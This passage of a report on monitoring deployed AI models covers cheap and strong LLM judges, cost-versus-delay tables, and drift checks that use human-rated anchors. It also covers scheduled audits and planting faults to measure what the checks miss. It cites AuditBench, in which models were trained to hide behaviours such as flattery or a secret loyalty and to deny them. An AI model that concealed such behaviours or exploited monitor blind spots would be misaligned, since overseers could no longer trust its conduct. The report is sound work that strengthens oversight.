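The more thorough check can also be a stronger AI model. Li studied monitoring with judges, which are language models that score another model's answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a strong judge that costs eight times as much per call scores only some of them to correct the cheap judge's errors. The monitor combines the evidence using e-values, separately for each topic and each quality, such as helpfulness.

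In the main test, each simulated stream had 1,200 answers. After the first 300, the answers on creative topics came from a set that the strong judge rated as unhelpful and the cheap judge rated as helpful. Monitors that relied on the cheap judge alone missed this fault in at least 92% of runs.

Li compared calling the strong judge at a fixed rate with starting at a low rate and calling it more often as evidence of a fault builds up. The table shows the results converted into dollars at the paper's prices. The median delay covers only the runs that raised an alarm.

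| How often the strong judge scores an answer | Cost per million answers | Median delay | Runs that never raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%, fixed** | $370 | 789 answers | 98% |
| **20%, fixed** | $510 | About 660 answers | 50% |
| **30%, fixed** | $670 | About 585 answers | 28% |
| **At least 2%, rising with evidence** | $330 | 750 answers | 95% |
| **At least 5%, rising with evidence** | $360 | 710 answers | 82% |
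| **At least 10%, rising with evidence** | $440 | 706 answers | 53% |
| **Every answer** | $1,560 | 327 answers | 2% |

None of these settings raised a false alarm on unchanged streams, but the cheapest ones almost never found the fault, so their median delays make them look better than they were. The streams ended 900 answers after the fault began, so some monitors might have caught it later. A service with millions of answers a day could wait longer, but one that handles a few hundred could not rely on the cheapest settings.

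When Li pooled the topics instead of separating them, the monitor never detected this fault, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of answers. One rule called the strong judge whenever the cheap judge's score was close to the acceptable minimum. It found the fault, but it made so many calls that it cost nearly 90% as much as scoring everything with the strong judge. Another rule based on the cheap judge's scores never increased the calls, because the cheap judge overrated the answers. Escalation worked better when it depended on the strong judge's earlier scores.

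### When the judge changes

The strong judge can change too, since it is also a model behind an API. If its scores fall, the operator cannot tell whether the product got worse or the judge became stricter. Li therefore added 200 anchors, answers that people had already rated. After every fifth live answer, the current judge rescores one anchor. The anchors and their human ratings never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings means the judge has changed.

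If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterwards, the system attributes the alarm to the judge. To test this, Li told the judge to score more strictly, which lowered most of its scores. The system wrongly attributed the alarm to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a limit of 50 answers, and in 10 with a limit of 300. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it made no such mistakes at the longer limit. Waiting longer cost little money but delayed the diagnosis when the product was at fault.

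Too few anchors made the system unreliable. In a test with a larger artificial change to the judge, the system used 50 anchors and rescored one after every twentieth answer. It wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A real upgrade of the judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, was harder to detect because it shifted scores only slightly. The system detected it in all 60 runs with the full set of anchors, but in only 4 with the smaller set.

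With 200 anchors and the strong judge scoring 30% of live answers, monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything. But if the judge and the product change at about the same time, the system attributes the change to the judge, so a real fault in the product may stay hidden until someone recalibrates the judge.

### Does adaptive sampling beat a fixed rate?

Escalation saved only a little money in these tests. Starting at a 10% rate and raising it with the evidence missed the fault about as often as a fixed 20% rate (53% of runs against 50%) and cost about 15% less. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) found even less benefit on a related problem, estimating an average when only some items can be given an expensive, accurate label. An existing method spends more of the labelling budget on items where a model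 is uncertain. On a survey dataset, labelling items at a uniform rate gave slightly more precise estimates than an equal mix of uniform labelling and this method. Results were similar on two other real datasets and an artificial one.

Li describes this as a proof that sampling based on uncertainty is no better than a fixed budget in the long run. The paper's theory shows only that if the labelling rate cannot depend on the current item, a standard learning method settles on the highest constant rate the budget allows. The theory also concerns averages, whereas a monitor has to detect changes. In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, described earlier, a change detector could skip half its observations with little extra delay. Adaptive sampling can therefore help, but an operator should compare it with a fixed rate on the same budget before relying on it.

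### Why some audits should have no trigger

If audits start only when cheap checks look suspicious, a fault in the checks' blind spot will never trigger one. A long run of clean results is no evidence that such a fault is absent. In the example with a 10% blind spot, an average of 0.4 blind-spot faults begin each year. By 64 days after an audit that found nothing, the chance that a new one has begun is about 7%. The operator therefore needs scheduled audits in addition to any that alarms trigger. A triggered investigation can replace the next scheduled audit if it is equally thorough.

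An earlier study of deployed machine-learning models, *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022), supports this. It considers an operator who sees every input to a model for free but has to pay an expert for a label showing whether the model's answer was right. The study compares three policies. Under the first, the operator buys labels on a regular schedule. Under the second, the operator buys them only when the inputs look unusual. Under the study's own policy, also called MLDEMON, the operator buys labels more often when the inputs look unusual but never goes longer than a set time without one.

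Ginart and colleagues tested the three policies on eight data streams, including spam emails, Australian weather and photographs in which more and more people wore masks. They scored each policy in three ways on every stream, according to how accurately it tracked the model's performance for a given number of labels. MLDEMON did best in 19 of the 24 comparisons and was at most 22% worse than the best policy in the others. The purely triggered policy was on average 62% worse than the best policy, and at least 90% worse in seven comparisons. It did best in a few comparisons where unusual inputs predicted the model's errors well.

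Ginart and colleagues also proved that a purely triggered policy has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever detector it uses. A model's accuracy can fall without any visible change in the inputs, for example if the right answers change. Regular labels limit the damage if accuracy changes gradually. If it can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, it can fall by at most three points in a month without labels. Many of the faults in deployed language models were sudden, so this limit on lost accuracy would not apply to them. Regular audits would still limit how long such faults last, if the audits can detect them.

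Operators also need to run some audits without waiting for an alarm, to find out how often cheap checks miss faults. Suppose 20 faults occur, the cheap checks detect 14, and the operator audits only after an alarm. The operator will know of only those 14 and might conclude that the cheap checks find everything. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy, the more thorough test, only when the PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so there is little information about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Statistical corrections exist, but according to the paper they are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

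The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial provided some of the missing information because it included biopsies of men with low PSA levels. According to *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship*, 17% of men with a level below 3 had prostate cancer. But in a study of cadavers, 12-sample biopsies found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, though they found 80% of the clinically significant ones. Similarly, comparing a cheap check with an imperfect audit can make the check's blind spot look smaller than it is, because the comparison won't reveal faults that both miss.

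### Estimating the blind spot with planted faults

Real faults are too rare to show quickly what share of them the cheap checks miss. If four occur a year, collecting ten takes two and a half years. A faster way is to plant known faults in a test copy of the system and count how many the checks miss.

The operator has to run the check many times on each planted fault, because a single run usually misses even a fault that the check can detect. Twenty independent runs would all miss such a fault only about 1% of the time, so a fault that all 20 miss is probably in the blind spot. Testing ten faults this way would take 200 runs and cost $20,000.

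If three of the ten faults escape, the estimated blind spot is 30%. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more faults would have only a 2.5% chance of escaping if the true figure were at the lower end, as would three or fewer if it were at the upper end.

This rough estimate is good enough to set an audit schedule. A 30% blind spot calls for an audit every 37 days. If the true figure is 7%, the best interval is 77 days, and auditing every 37 days raises the combined cost of auditing and waiting by about 28%. If the true figure is 65%, the best interval is 25 days, and the 37-day schedule raises that cost by about 8%. The estimate is much less useful for showing that the blind spot is small. Even if the checks had caught all ten planted faults, the blind spot could be as large as 31%. To be 95% confident that it was below 1%, the operator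 would need to plant about 300 faults, and the checks would have to catch them all.

Planted faults can also measure an audit's sensitivity, which the running example assumed to be 0.95. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict how stroke patients will fare. For example, some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times, without being told that a flaw might be planted, and could see only the copy's predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The 95% confidence interval was 80% to 99%, wider than 72 independent runs would give, because three audits of the same copy tend to succeed or fail together.

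Counting only the misses would have made these audits look better than they were. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to meet the test's threshold. About 15% of the 1,089 described problems the researchers could not find in the model at all.

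The result also depends on which faults the researchers plant and how. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses per investigation. With its best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 58% of investigations. The rate was about 85% for the half of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, which implies about 31% for the half that had learned it from example conversations. An operator's estimate of how many faults an audit misses would therefore depend heavily on which of these methods they used to plant them.

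Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but models that deferred too much to users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it transcripts from an automated testing tool, it found the deferential models in 41 of 64 and the animal-welfare models in 37, though its overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. An auditor could therefore do better by running both kinds of investigation than by repeating either one.

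Planted faults probably make the blind spot look smaller than it is, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Liu and Yang also wrote a conventional script to look for the three kinds of flaw they had planted. It found all 24, but this is little evidence of how well it would detect a fourth kind. To reduce this problem, different people should plant the faults and build the checks, and those who plant the faults should keep some secret for later tests.

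When an audit finds a new kind of fault, the operator can often write a cheap check for it. In the running example, if these checks shrank the blind spot from 30% to 10%, the operator would save about $1,650 a day, or $600,000 a year, and could audit every 64 days instead of every 37. The operator would need to plant new faults to confirm the improvement, because the new checks would be certain to do well on the old ones.
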